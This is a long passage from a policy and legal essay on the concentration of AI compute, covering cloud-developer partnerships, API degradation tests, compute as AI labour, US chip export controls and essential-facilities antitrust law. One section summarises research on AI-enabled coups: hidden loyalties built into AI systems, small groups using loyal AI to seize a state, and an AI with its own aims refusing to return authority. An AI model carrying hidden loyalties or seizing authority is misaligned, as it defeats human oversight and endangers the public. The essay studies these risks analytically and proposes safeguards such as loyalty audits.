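Cloud companies that invest in AI developers have a further reason to favour some customers over others. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its power to demand internal documents to study the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic, in which the cloud companies had invested about $24 billion in total. The FTC's staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), found that the cloud companies received shares or rights to profits, and that the developers had to spend a large part of the money on their investors' clouds.

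The report suggests that a cloud company could limit the compute it supplies to other developers to protect its investment. Shortages made this a practical concern. In 2023, one cloud company wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed accelerators for short periods and couldn't sign long contracts. In a document from one cloud company, staff complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips. These documents show that large customers crowded out small ones, but the report describes no case of a cloud company withholding chips from a developer because it competed with a partner.

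The partnerships also gave cloud companies information about firms they compete with. At least one could see its partner's revenue trends every week, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Cloud companies that sell many developers' models can also see which are popular, even when they have no stake in the developer. A cloud company can use such information to decide which products to copy, without degrading anyone's service.

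Leaving was slow as well as expensive. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later.

In at least one partnership, the contract protected the cloud company from unequal treatment by barring the developer from releasing a new model through its own API before launching it on the partner's cloud. A large investor could negotiate this protection, but a small software company lacks the bargaining power to get it.

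The FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they drew on documents from only five companies, up to September 2024. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented in part. In August 2025, Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still described the report's significance as uncertain under the new administration. The partnerships have become less exclusive, as OpenAI and Anthropic now rent from several cloud companies.

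### Efficiency, full capacity and safety

A competitor can get worse service for innocent reasons, such as the provider's own app running closer to the machines. To distinguish these from deliberate slowing, Besanson suggests sending identical requests through the provider's app and its public API at the same time of day, comparing customers in the same region and on the same price plan, and repeating the test for months. Besanson and Celani would flag differences of more than 15% in the slowest responses or in refused requests if they persist over a seven-day window and no objective criterion explains them.

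The test's two requests are never quite identical because apps add their own instructions, searches and stored answers, so some difference is unavoidable. The test would also miss a provider that slows only one competitor while treating other API customers well, unless the auditors tested that competitor's account. A provider that attributes the difference to location could offer to run competitors' software in the same data centre at a reasonable price. Refusing without a good reason would weaken that explanation.

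A shortage of machines should affect the provider's own products too, especially at busy hours, and should end when new machines arrive. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had become worse and speculated that Anthropic had diverted compute to Mythos. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that when the company later obtained a new cluster, it doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code for most paid plans and substantially raised API limits for its Opus models. This fits a shortage better than exclusion, because limits had also restricted Anthropic's own product, and API customers got higher limits too. But an outsider can't be sure that Anthropic treated both groups equally without knowing how it divided the new capacity.

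A shortage of compute does not fully explain the Windsurf case. A provider without enough compute has to turn some customers away, and it can reasonably favour those it expects to keep. But Anthropic apparently had enough to serve Claude 4 to three of Windsurf's competitors, and Kaplan said the reported purchase of Windsurf was the main reason for Anthropic's decision.

Safety is the hardest explanation to test because the provider often knows most about the danger. Restricting a model that could help criminals attack computer systems may benefit the public even if it also benefits the provider. Besanson would presume a restriction legitimate if the provider publishes its reasons, includes everyone with a comparable legitimate need and sets out the conditions for wider release. He judged that Project Glasswing met these conditions in April 2026. Its partners included Google and Microsoft,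 which compete with Anthropic, so commercial exclusion is a less likely motive. It also helps to check whether the provider uses the restricted model to build its own commercial products, because that would give it an advantage over excluded competitors even if its safety concerns were sincere.

OpenAI said it cut off Cursor because SpaceX might break its terms of service. That explanation would be hard to believe if OpenAI kept supplying other customers with similar histories of breaking its terms. Outsiders would need records that OpenAI holds to check this.

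## How control of compute becomes wider power

When Windsurf and Cursor lost a supplier, the harm stayed within the market for coding tools. The effects of such a loss would spread much further if AI did a large part of the work that people do now, because whoever allocated compute would also decide who could get that work done.

### From compute to labour

An employer who wants more work done hires people, who can ask for more money, refuse an order or leave. A company that uses AI agents rents accelerators instead, and the number of agents it can run at once is

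AI workers = accelerators × tokens per second per accelerator ÷ tokens per second per worker

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that Anthropic rents from SpaceX, has a capacity of about 300,000 H100 equivalents. In the earlier example, eight B200s running Mistral Large 4 produced 10,000 tokens a second under ideal conditions, or roughly 550 for each H100 equivalent. If real conditions cut this to 250, the whole site does inference, and each AI worker uses 50 tokens a second around the clock, including its hidden reasoning, the site can support 1.5 million workers at once. Working at a human pace for 168 hours a week, they would do the work of 6.3 million full-time employees, who each work about 40.

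The result depends heavily on how much each worker has to reason:

| Tokens per second per worker | Workers at once | Equivalent full-time employees |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,500,000 | 6,300,000 |
| 500 | 150,000 | 630,000 |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 63,000 |

The example leaves out the compute that agents use to read files and web pages, and including it would lower every row. It also assumes that a worker's output is as good as a person's, which is true of only some tasks.

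If everyone's models and software were equally efficient, a company's share of AI labour would equal its share of inference compute. Its share of all labour in a field would be smaller, because people would still do some of the work. A company with 25% of the compute, in a field where AI does 40% of the work, would control 10% of the labour. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. However, it rents much of it out, and in normal times the customers who rent compute control the AI they run on it.

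But SpaceX can end Anthropic's lease with 90 days' notice, and on the assumptions above Anthropic would then lose 1.5 million AI workers. No employer could lose a human workforce of that size because of a single decision by another company.

Output depends on more than compute. A thousand agents looking for the same bug duplicate one another's work, and a million agents designing medicines still need laboratories and clinical trials. A share of compute turns into a share of economic power most directly in work done entirely on a computer, such as programming.

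*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* describes how decisions about service can become a form of "private governance". A provider's terms can determine which research customers may do, what content they may produce and when they lose their accounts. According to the paper, the risk to people's rights is greatest where a service is important to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them. A company whose whole workforce runs on one provider's machines could be in that position, especially in a shortage, while a company that rents eight accelerators from one of many neoclouds is not.

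### Ord's argument about inference scaling

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers what happens if AI improves mainly because models use more compute to answer each request, rather than because developers train bigger models. In the older pattern, a developer needed an enormous number of chips for training and could then use them to run a great many copies of the finished model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated "millions" of copies. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference compute to reach the same ability, the developer can run only 1% as many on the same chips, which is the difference between the first and last rows of the table.

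Ord finds this reassuring because the first systems able to do a person's job might cost more than the person's wages, which would give society some time to study them before they changed the economy.

Someone who steals or downloads a model's weights still has to pay for inference, so if inference is most of the cost, free weights save little. Ord concludes that open-weight models would become somewhat less valuable to users, which would make access to compute more important. Users who pay more would also get more capable AI, in addition to more of it. OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for the versions of its models that used the most inference, and a rich customer could spend 1,000 times more on a hard mathematical problem than on an easy one.

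But Ord also sees ways the same change could reduce concentration. When most of the cost comes from training, a company can spread it over more customers, which favours a few very large firms. That advantage shrinks when each answer is expensive, so smaller firms may be able to compete. They could also run inference in many modest data centres.

All this depends on the assumption that training bigger models brings only slow progress while more inference keeps improving results. Ord accepts that current inference methods often reach a plateau that extra compute can't overcome, and that they help most where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Developers have also continued to build larger models. Mistral's biggest open model grew by more than half in less than a year, but Mistral is catching up, so its growth is weak evidence of what the leaders are doing.

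Falling prices are a bigger objection. If the cost of reaching a given level of performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, the decline would cancel out a hundredfold increase in inference costs in less than two years. Only the largest compute owners could afford the first human-level workers during that time, and a company might use it to gain a lead in other ways.

### Models that stay inside the company

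A developer can also use inference compute to improve its next model. In a method that Ord calls iterated distillation and amplification, the developer lets a model reason at length, trains a new model to reach the same answers without the long reasoning, and repeats the process with the new model.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go, learned in this way. In each round, the current version played 25,000 games against itself, searching thousands of possible continuations to choose better moves than it could without searching. DeepMind then trained it to predict the moves that the search had found. Within 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days its rating was 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Even without searching, it played at a professional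 level.

Go has clear rules and a definite winner, so success at Go is weak evidence about general-purpose models. Ord wrote in October 2025 that nobody had yet seen a laboratory use the method successfully on a language model, and that it might stall quickly or work only in fields such as mathematics and coding.

If inference can be used to train stronger models, a compute owner can either sell time on its machines or use them to build a model that only its own staff can use. Outsiders may not know that the model exists. Ord points out that the European Union's AI Act counts inference used this way as training compute but requires oversight only when a developer places the model on the EU market. He therefore suggests requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near term.

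A developer that rents its computers depends on their owner even for its secret projects. The owner can see how much compute the developer uses, though not what it is used for, and can end the lease. Google and SpaceX develop models and own their computers, so no one could stop their projects by ending a lease.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider the most extreme use of an AI workforce, which is seizing a state. People who seize a state have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers to carry out orders and officials to run the administration. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. A small group with AI systems able to do this work would need far fewer people to cooperate.

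"AI-Enabled Coups" warns that leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally, that developers could build hidden loyalties into systems that armies or governments later use, and that a small group could gain exclusive access to abilities such as planning, weapons design and cyber attack. Compute matters most for exclusive access. A group with far more compute than anyone else can run more copies of its best model, and it can slow its rivals by denying them machines.

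The argument depends on three assumptions, each open to challenge: AI will match or surpass human experts in these fields, a small group will control it, and that group can turn work done on computers into physical force.

Data centres are large, immobile and dependent on the electricity grid. A government that still commands its police and army can shut down a rebellious company's AI workforce by cutting the power, which makes a coup by a company much harder than one by people already in government. The conspirators would also have to trust AI systems with weapons or administration before they could check how those systems behaved with real authority, and an AI with aims of its own might not give that authority back.

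Competitors are another obstacle. If open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, other groups will soon have similar abilities, provided they also have the compute to use them. But if AI is speeding up its own development, even a four-month lead could grow instead of closing. People who accept the other assumptions would probably disagree most about how fast the leader pulls ahead.

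Davidson and his co-authors propose rules that bar AI systems from helping with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to powerful capabilities for several independent bodies. Spreading access also requires spreading compute, because a body that is allowed to use a model but has no machines of its own can be cut off when it most needs the model.

### Why governments can use compute as a lever

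Governments have other reasons to be interested in compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that four properties make compute easier to govern than data and algorithms, the other technical inputs to AI. The last column of the table adds how each property weakens when compute is used for inference instead of training.

| Property | What a government can do with it | Where it is weaker for inference |
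|---|---|---|
| Detectable: large systems need thousands of chips and a great deal of power | Find the sites | Operators can spread inference over many smaller sites |
| Excludable: a chip is a physical object that its owner can withhold | Deny chips, or time on them, to particular users | Chips already sold keep working and can change hands |
| Quantifiable: people can measure, report and verify computing power | Set thresholds for rules | The amount of computing does not reveal its purpose |
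| Concentrated supply: a few firms dominate key steps in making chips | Reach the whole industry through those firms | Older chips and small models are enough for some uses |

According to Sastry and colleagues, these properties could help governments see who is developing and using advanced AI, influence which systems get built, and enforce rules. For example, an international registry could track chips, and cloud providers could report very large training runs. Some proposals go much further, such as hardware that an authority could disable remotely, or rules requiring several parties to agree before a risky training run can start. The 19 co-authors disagreed about which of these measures would be desirable.

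They also warn that the same measures could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power. To limit these risks, they suggest, among other things, leaving small-scale computing alone, periodically reviewing the list of controlled technologies and giving every control procedural safeguards. Several of them worked at OpenAI, a large user of this compute, but many others came from universities and research institutes.

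### American controls on chips and remote access

The United States has used its control of compute most openly. Since October 2022 it has gradually extended export controls on advanced chips to limit Chinese companies' access to compute, though the controls have not always tightened. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security changed how it reviews applications to export certain chips to China (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The new policy's conditions include a cap on shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number the maker ships to customers in the United States. American customers also get priority in supply, and the Chinese buyer must check its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

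Remote access was a gap in controls designed for physical goods. A Chinese company that could not import an accelerator could rent one in Malaysia and send it work over the internet. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* restricted this. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese.

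Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains that "significant" means a total processing performance of more than 12 million. Total processing performance is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, enough for about 3,800 AI workers on the assumptions used for Colossus 1. An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among several linked data centres. The limit applies even if the chips are inside foreign-made equipment, or if the operator starts serving Chinese companies only after the chips arrive.

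The Bureau says the control aims to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models, but it also covers inference. The only kind of work it exempts is commercial recommendation, such as choosing what an online shop shows its visitors. A Chinese company can still download an open-weight model, but above the limit it can no longer rely on American chips abroad to run it. It can use chips inside China, including Huawei's, or rent smaller amounts of compute.

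Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". SemiAnalysis estimates that the 300 megawatts that lost their foreign tenants could power about 144,000 chips in Nvidia's GB300 systems. Parekh reports an expectation that suppliers will redirect chips from Southeast Asia to the United States, so American customers may gain compute that Asian customers have lost.

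The rule also affects companies with no connection to China. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau considers more likely than most countries to pass them on. Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them. An Indonesian cloud company may therefore have to wait for chips that an American competitor in the same city can receive immediately. This probably strengthens American hyperscalers abroad and gives Indonesian start-ups fewer independent providers on which to run open-weight models. The Bureau has also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

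The same rule formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled worldwide exports of chips and some model weights. The American government has given up a planned control on weights while tightening its control of computing hardware, which it has a better chance of enforcing.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the new rule on 16 November and put it into force three days later, with public comments accepted until January. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written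 by BIS". Within days, a few officials in one country decided which companies in Asia could keep renting large amounts of compute.

### Supervision or dispersal

People who fear that criminals or hostile states will misuse AI have reason to prefer concentrated compute. A regulator can inspect ten large operators more easily than ten thousand small ones, and large operators can afford staff to check customers and keep records. Ord expects customer checks, data-centre monitoring and export controls to become less effective as inference spreads to more providers. The November rule depends on a fairly small number of data-centre operators knowing who ultimately owns their customers.

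People who fear that those who control compute will abuse it have reason to prefer dispersed ownership. If one company or government controls most of the compute, a single bad decision affects everyone, and its victims have nowhere else to go. With a hundred independent owners, an abuser needs many of them to cooperate, much as a coup needs the cooperation of many soldiers. Dispersal also protects against honest mistakes, such as a safety policy that wrongly excludes a whole profession.

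The disagreement is partly about how much compute a serious harm requires. Sastry and colleagues note that specialised models can have dangerous abilities without using much compute. Ord adds that someone who wants help with only a few dangerous tasks, such as obtaining a biological weapon, can afford a great deal of inference on each. Supervising large clusters would miss many of these users, so this danger is a weaker argument for concentration than it first appears. But replacing a large workforce takes hundreds of thousands of accelerators, which are hard to hide however many companies own them.

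Ownership can also be separate from supervision, with many independent companies owning large clusters and reporting to the same regulator. This would make abuse by an owner harder while keeping the machines under supervision, but it would require more inspections and create more chances for evasion. The regulator could still order every owner to refuse the same customer, as the American government has in effect done to large Chinese tenants. Only courts, legislatures or compute outside that government's reach can limit that power. Huawei's chips give Chinese companies some compute outside American control, but an Indonesian start-up has few alternatives to chips that fall under American rules.

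## The law of essential facilities in the United States and Europe

American and European courts both start from the rule that a firm may refuse a customer, though they can sometimes order it to serve one. In Colgate (1919), the US Supreme Court recognised a firm's general right to choose whom it deals with, and the U.S. Department of Justice treats that decision as the starting point for the law on refusals. In the United States, the exceptions fall under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the competition law of 1890, which forbids monopolising a market. In Europe, they fall under Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which forbids a dominant firm from abusing its position. Neither provision mentions essential facilities, so judges have worked out the law case by case.

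### The American cases before 2004

In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912), the government asked the Supreme Court to split the association back into three independent systems. The Court instead let the combination continue if it became the "impartial agent" of every railway that had to use it. The fourteen owners had 90 days to submit a plan that let any existing or future railway become a joint owner on equal terms. The plan also had to give railways that only wanted to use the tracks terms as close as possible to the owners' own, in both the character and cost of the service. The federal trial court would settle disputes and would break up the system if the owners failed to produce an acceptable plan.

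The rule from the St. Louis case is that competitors who jointly own every practical way into a market must let others in on equal terms. Justice Lurton called the situation there "most extraordinary" and wrote that railways could ordinarily keep a shared terminal to themselves, because others could build their own. John Taladay, a competition lawyer writing in Competition Policy International's *Essential Digital Facilities* (2023), describes the case as a group boycott, which makes it weaker authority for imposing a duty on a single owner.

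The Supreme Court did impose such a duty on a single owner in Otter Tail (1973). The Otter Tail Power Company sold electricity in 465 of the 510 towns in its part of Minnesota and the Dakotas, under franchises of 10 to 20 years. When its franchises in four of these towns expired, the residents voted to set up municipal systems. A town could run its own local wires, but it had to buy power wholesale and bring it in over transmission lines, and two of the towns, Elbow Lake and Hankinson, could reach only Otter Tail's. The company refused to sell them power and also refused to "wheel" it, which means carrying power that other suppliers were willing to sell. Elbow Lake built its own generating plant, and Hankinson gave up and renewed the franchise.

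The Court held, by four votes to three, that Otter Tail had illegally used its monopoly to foreclose competition. The company had argued that competition law did not apply because the Federal Power Commission could already order connections between utilities. But the Commission's power was limited, and Congress had removed from the 1935 Federal Power Act a general duty to carry other suppliers' electricity. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the majority inferred from this deletion that Congress had left decisions about carrying power to the utilities' business judgement, and that these decisions were therefore subject to competition law. Justice Stewart, dissenting, thought the deletion showed that Congress had chosen not to force utilities to carry others' power and had left disputes to the Commission.

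Neither case used the phrase "essential facilities doctrine". Taladay dates its first known use by a court to 1977. The best-known version of the test comes from *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co.* (1983), decided by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago. MCI was a new long-distance telephone company that could reach its customers only through AT&T's local networks, and AT&T refused it some of the connections it needed. The law professor Thomas Nachbar (2023), in *Essential Facilities and the Law of the Hammer*, quotes the court's four elements, which in simpler words are:

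1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist denies the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

AT&T's main defence was that it had honestly believed its regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), did not require the connections. The Seventh Circuit accepted that an honest belief with a reasonable basis in regulatory policy would excuse a refusal. But it upheld the jury's finding of bad faith, partly because AT&T's internal documents contained proposals for "buying time" through "delaying tactics".

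The jury also found that AT&T had deliberately given MCI inferior connections. AT&T insisted on joining the two networks at each customer's premises, although its own study had predicted worse service and higher costs. The court upheld this finding too, so under the MCI decision a monopolist could break the law by degrading a competitor's service, even without cutting it off.

Aspen Skiing (1985) concerned a facility that few people would call essential. One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller rival, Highlands, owned the fourth. For years they sold a joint six-day pass. After a dispute over dividing the revenue, the larger company ended the arrangement and refused to sell Highlands lift tickets for its mountains, even at full retail price. Highlands' market share fell from about 20% to 11% in four years.

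The Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict against the larger company. The company had turned away sales that a business would normally want and ended an arrangement that skiers liked, without a convincing efficiency reason. The jury could therefore infer that it was giving up short-term profit to weaken a competitor. Because this reasoning was enough to uphold the verdict, the Court found it unnecessary to consider the essential facilities doctrine.

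### How Trinko narrowed the American rule

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required established local telephone companies to share their networks with new competitors. Verizon, the established company in New York State, failed to fill competitors' orders properly, and regulators penalized it. A law firm that bought telephone service from one of those competitors then sued Verizon under the Sherman Act, and the Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004).

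The Court placed Aspen Skiing at or near the outer limit of liability and found Verizon's conduct beyond that limit. As Mondaq's *US Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Trinko Decision* explains, Verizon had dealt with its competitors only because a statute forced it to, so its unwillingness to share revealed nothing about its motives. It also had not refused them anything that it already sold to the public. The Court described the essential facilities doctrine as the work of lower courts and saw "no need either to recognize it or to repudiate it here".

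Regulation counted against the claim because the Court reasoned that the doctrine has no purpose where an agency can already compel access. Additional court orders would bring little benefit and might do harm if they were mistaken. Otter Tail took a different approach, but the two decisions can be reconciled because the Federal Power Commission had only limited power to order connections, while the 1996 Act set out detailed sharing duties that regulators were enforcing.

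Hovenkamp (2022), in *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech*, finds that most federal appeals courts responded to *Trinko* by demanding proof that plaintiffs can hardly ever provide. A monopolist that has never dealt with its competitors is now very unlikely to lose a refusal-to-deal case. The risk is greater, though still small, for one that has dealt with them and then stops for no good business reason.

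### The European cases from Commercial Solvents to Microsoft

The European line of cases begins with a 1974 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice against Commercial Solvents, an American company that dominated the supply of a raw material for the tuberculosis drug ethambutol. The company had decided to make the drug itself through its Italian subsidiary and stopped supplying Zoja, an Italian manufacturer. The Court held that a dominant supplier may not cut off an existing customer to reserve the downstream market for itself if the refusal risks eliminating all competition from that customer.

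Magill (1995) extended the duty to intellectual property and to a firm that had never been a customer. Broadcasters in Ireland and the United Kingdom each published a weekly guide to their own television programmes, and they used their copyright in the listings to stop Magill, an Irish publisher, from printing a single guide to all the channels. The Court accepted that owners may normally refuse a licence, but found these circumstances exceptional because the broadcasters were the only source of the information, viewers wanted a product that none of the broadcasters offered, and the refusal had no justification.

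Bronner (1998) set the strict conditions that European courts still apply to an input that a firm built for its own use. Oscar Bronner published *Der Standard*, which had about 3.6% of Austria's daily newspaper circulation. Its competitor Mediaprint had about 47% and ran the only nationwide early-morning home-delivery service. Bronner offered to pay a reasonable price to join it. The Court held that Mediaprint would have to agree only if three conditions were all met:

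- Refusal would be likely to eliminate all competition from Bronner in the daily newspaper market.
- Mediaprint had no objective justification for refusing.
- The service was indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute.

Bronner failed the last condition. It could sell its paper by post, in shops and at kiosks, even if these were less convenient. Showing that a newspaper as small as *Der Standard* could not afford its own delivery service was not enough. Bronner had to show that a second nationwide service would be uneconomic even for newspapers with a circulation similar to Mediaprint's. If the cost of a delivery round is fixed, a publisher with 3.6% of circulation pays about 13 times as much per copy as one with 47%. A duty based on what the applicant can afford would therefore protect almost every small competitor, whereas the *Bronner* test protects competitors only where nobody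 could build a rival facility.

IMS Health (2004) combined the tests from Magill and Bronner. IMS sold data on medicine sales in Germany, organised by a copyrighted map of 1,860 areas that had become the industry standard. A competitor, NDC Health, found that customers would not buy data arranged differently. The Court held that refusing a licence is abusive if the input is indispensable, the refusal is unjustified and would exclude all competition in a secondary market, and the applicant intends to offer something new that customers want, not merely copy the owner's product. The owner need not have sold the input before, because a potential market for it is enough.

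The General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, loosened these conditions in Microsoft (2007). It upheld the European Commission's decision against Microsoft for withholding the technical information that competing makers of server software needed for their products to work properly with Windows. Competitors did not have to identify a particular new product that Microsoft was blocking, since it was enough that the refusal held back technical development. They also did not have to be about to disappear, because the law protects effective competition, and a few competitors surviving in small niches did not provide it.

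### When an input need not be indispensable

In Slovak Telekom (2021), a telephone company had a legal duty to let competitors use its local lines but offered them access on unfair terms. The Court of Justice held that the Commission did not have to prove the lines indispensable. Under Bronner, a firm is generally free to decide whether to share, but regulation had already required Slovak Telekom to do so. Regulation therefore has nearly opposite effects in Europe and the United States, where Verizon's duty to share helped it defeat the claim in Trinko.

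Android Auto (2025) removed the indispensability requirement for many platforms. Enel, an Italian energy company, had an app for finding and booking electric car charging points. Google refused to make it work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen, though drivers could still use the app on their phones. The Court of Justice held that Bronner does not apply to a platform whose owner developed it for other firms' apps as well as its own. A refusal can be abusive even if the app remains viable without access, as long as access would make it more attractive to consumers. Google could justify a refusal by showing that an app threatened the security or integrity of the platform, or that making it work was technically impossible. Otherwise it had to do the necessary work within a reasonable time and could charge an appropriate fee.

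The Commission has since gone further, ordering Meta to readmit competing AI assistants to WhatsApp free of charge, according to Schrepel's *The price of an open door* (2026). Meta had opened WhatsApp's business interface to companies of all sizes in 2022, and assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Perplexity later used it to answer users' questions. Schrepel notes that no previous Commission order under Article 102 had set a price of zero, and that this one leaves open what fee Meta could lawfully charge.

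### The Commission's 2026 guidelines

On 3 September 2026 the European Commission adopted its first full guidelines on how dominant firms can unlawfully exclude competitors. According to the Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU* (2026), they replace its 2009 guidance on enforcement priorities, which it has withdrawn. They do not bind the EU courts.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) divide access cases into two groups. They reserve the term "refusal to supply" for cases in which an owner established or developed an input solely for its own use and then refuses to share it. The strict test applies to these cases. The applicant must need the input to enter the market or remain viable there, and must be unable to duplicate it realistically or get an equivalent elsewhere. The refusal must also be capable of eliminating all effective competition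 from the applicant. A substitute normally defeats the claim even if it is less advantageous.

All other cases are "access restrictions". The Commission then has to show only that the firm departed from normal competition and that its conduct is capable of excluding competitors. Possible examples include:

- cutting off an existing customer that competes with the firm and places ordinary orders
- restricting an input that the firm developed for others to use
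- breaking a duty to give access that comes from legislation, regulation or a contract
- hindering access through unfair terms or slow replies

An input need not be indispensable in these cases, although exclusion is more likely if the input is important. The test that applies can therefore depend on why a firm built something, so machines that a cloud company rents out may be subject to a different test from machines it keeps for itself. Following a December 2025 judgment about the oil company Lukoil in Bulgaria, the Commission also treats an input that a firm bought in a competitive procedure as if the firm had built it.

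The law firm White & Case reports in *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach* that the 2024 draft relied more heavily on presumptions of harm than the final version does. Abbott (2026) objects in *Competing Too Well* that even the final version leaves the Commission considerable room to decide when vigorous competition becomes unlawful. This concern is reasonable for access restrictions, because "normal competition" is a much vaguer standard than the absence of any substitute. A company can at least predict which group its case will fall into if it can show what it built the input for.

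### The two tests compared

American courts usually look for a market share above 70% before finding monopoly power, and almost never find it below 50%, according to Taladay. The European threshold for dominance is lower. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026) reports that dominance is generally unlikely below 40%, though the Commission does not rule it out.

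| Issue | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | Monopoly, usually a share above 70% | Dominance, usually a share of at least 40% |
| Status of the doctrine | Some appeals courts apply MCI's four elements; the Supreme Court has never adopted the doctrine | The Court of Justice applies the Bronner conditions |
| Need for the input | The competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it | No real or potential substitute, if the owner developed it solely for itself; otherwise a lower standard |
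| Effect on competition | Control must give the owner power to eliminate competition in the next market | A refusal must be able to eliminate all effective competition from the applicant; a restriction must be able to exclude competitors |
| Past dealing | Ending a voluntary and profitable arrangement is the strongest evidence | Cutting off an existing customer can be abusive even if the input is not indispensable |
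| Existing regulation | A regulator able to order access weighs against the claim | Breaking a regulatory duty to give access supports the claim |
| Intellectual property | No generally accepted special test | The refusal must also hold back a new product or technical development |
| Poor terms | Trinko makes these claims difficult | Unfair terms or delays can be abusive |

When an owner built a facility only for itself and has never shared it, the applicant usually loses in both the United States and Europe. The two systems differ most when the owner already has customers and starts to treat some of them badly.

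### The case against the doctrine

The classic criticism is *Essential Facilities: An Epithet in Need of Limiting Principles* (1989), by the Harvard law professor Phillip Areeda. He worried that once a court had called something essential, it would order sharing without asking whether sharing did any good. He proposed six limits. A duty to share should be very exceptional, and it should apply only if the competitor cannot compete effectively without the facility and cannot practically replicate it. Courts should order sharing only if it is likely to lower prices or to increase output or innovation. A legitimate business reason should always excuse a refusal, and evidence of a wish to beat competitors should carry little weight. No court should order access that it cannot supervise.

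An order to share a facility is difficult to supervise because the court must also control the price. An owner that can charge whatever it likes can effectively refuse access by charging too much. The Supreme Court avoided this problem at St. Louis because the fourteen owners were separate railways that paid the terminal's charges themselves, and the charges only covered costs. Requiring equal terms was therefore enough to protect outsiders. When a single firm owns the facility and also competes with its users, it pays the access charge to itself, so an equal charge does not restrain it. A court then has to work out a reasonable price and update it as costs and technology change.

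Nachbar criticizes Areeda's limits and finds some of them too vague to guide a court. Areeda wanted courts to order sharing only where a regulator could supervise it, but the Supreme Court in Trinko treated the presence of a regulator as a reason not to intervene. Nachbar's main objection is that the doctrine focuses on the facility rather than the owner's reason for refusing to share it. He illustrates this with a 1992 Supreme Court case in which Kodak stopped selling parts to independent firms that repaired its photocopiers. The parts were essential, the repairers had no other source and Kodak could easily have supplied them, so the doctrine's four elements alone would have been enough to find Kodak liable. But the case against Kodak was convincing because of evidence of a wider pattern of anticompetitive conduct, which the elements would have made irrelevant.

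Nachbar concludes that access is better understood as a remedy than as a theory of liability. A court should first find that a firm has monopoly power and has used it anticompetitively, and only then consider whether to order sharing. Asking whether an input is essential could still help to establish market power. He also doubts that the doctrine makes cases simpler overall. The FCC needed years of proceedings to define and manage the connections when it required AT&T to open its network to providers of other services.

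The other major objection is that owners will invest less if they have to share the result. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court warned that forced sharing might reduce the incentive of the monopolist, the competitor or both to build useful facilities. If Mediaprint had been forced to deliver *Der Standard* cheaply, for example, other publishers would have had less reason to jointly create a second delivery service, and Austria would probably have kept only one.

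### Hovenkamp's defence and the replies

Hovenkamp takes seriously the concern that forced sharing discourages investment, but argues that it applies to only one kind of refusal. He imagines a company that builds the only satellites able to bring fast internet to rural areas. In a "primary" refusal, the company does not let competing internet providers use the satellites. In a "secondary" refusal, it blocks other firms' internet telephone services so that its customers have to use its own. Forced sharing in the primary case would reduce the profits that paid for the satellites. If the company had to stop blocking rival telephone services, it would keep its satellite monopoly and lose only the power to extend it into internet telephone service.

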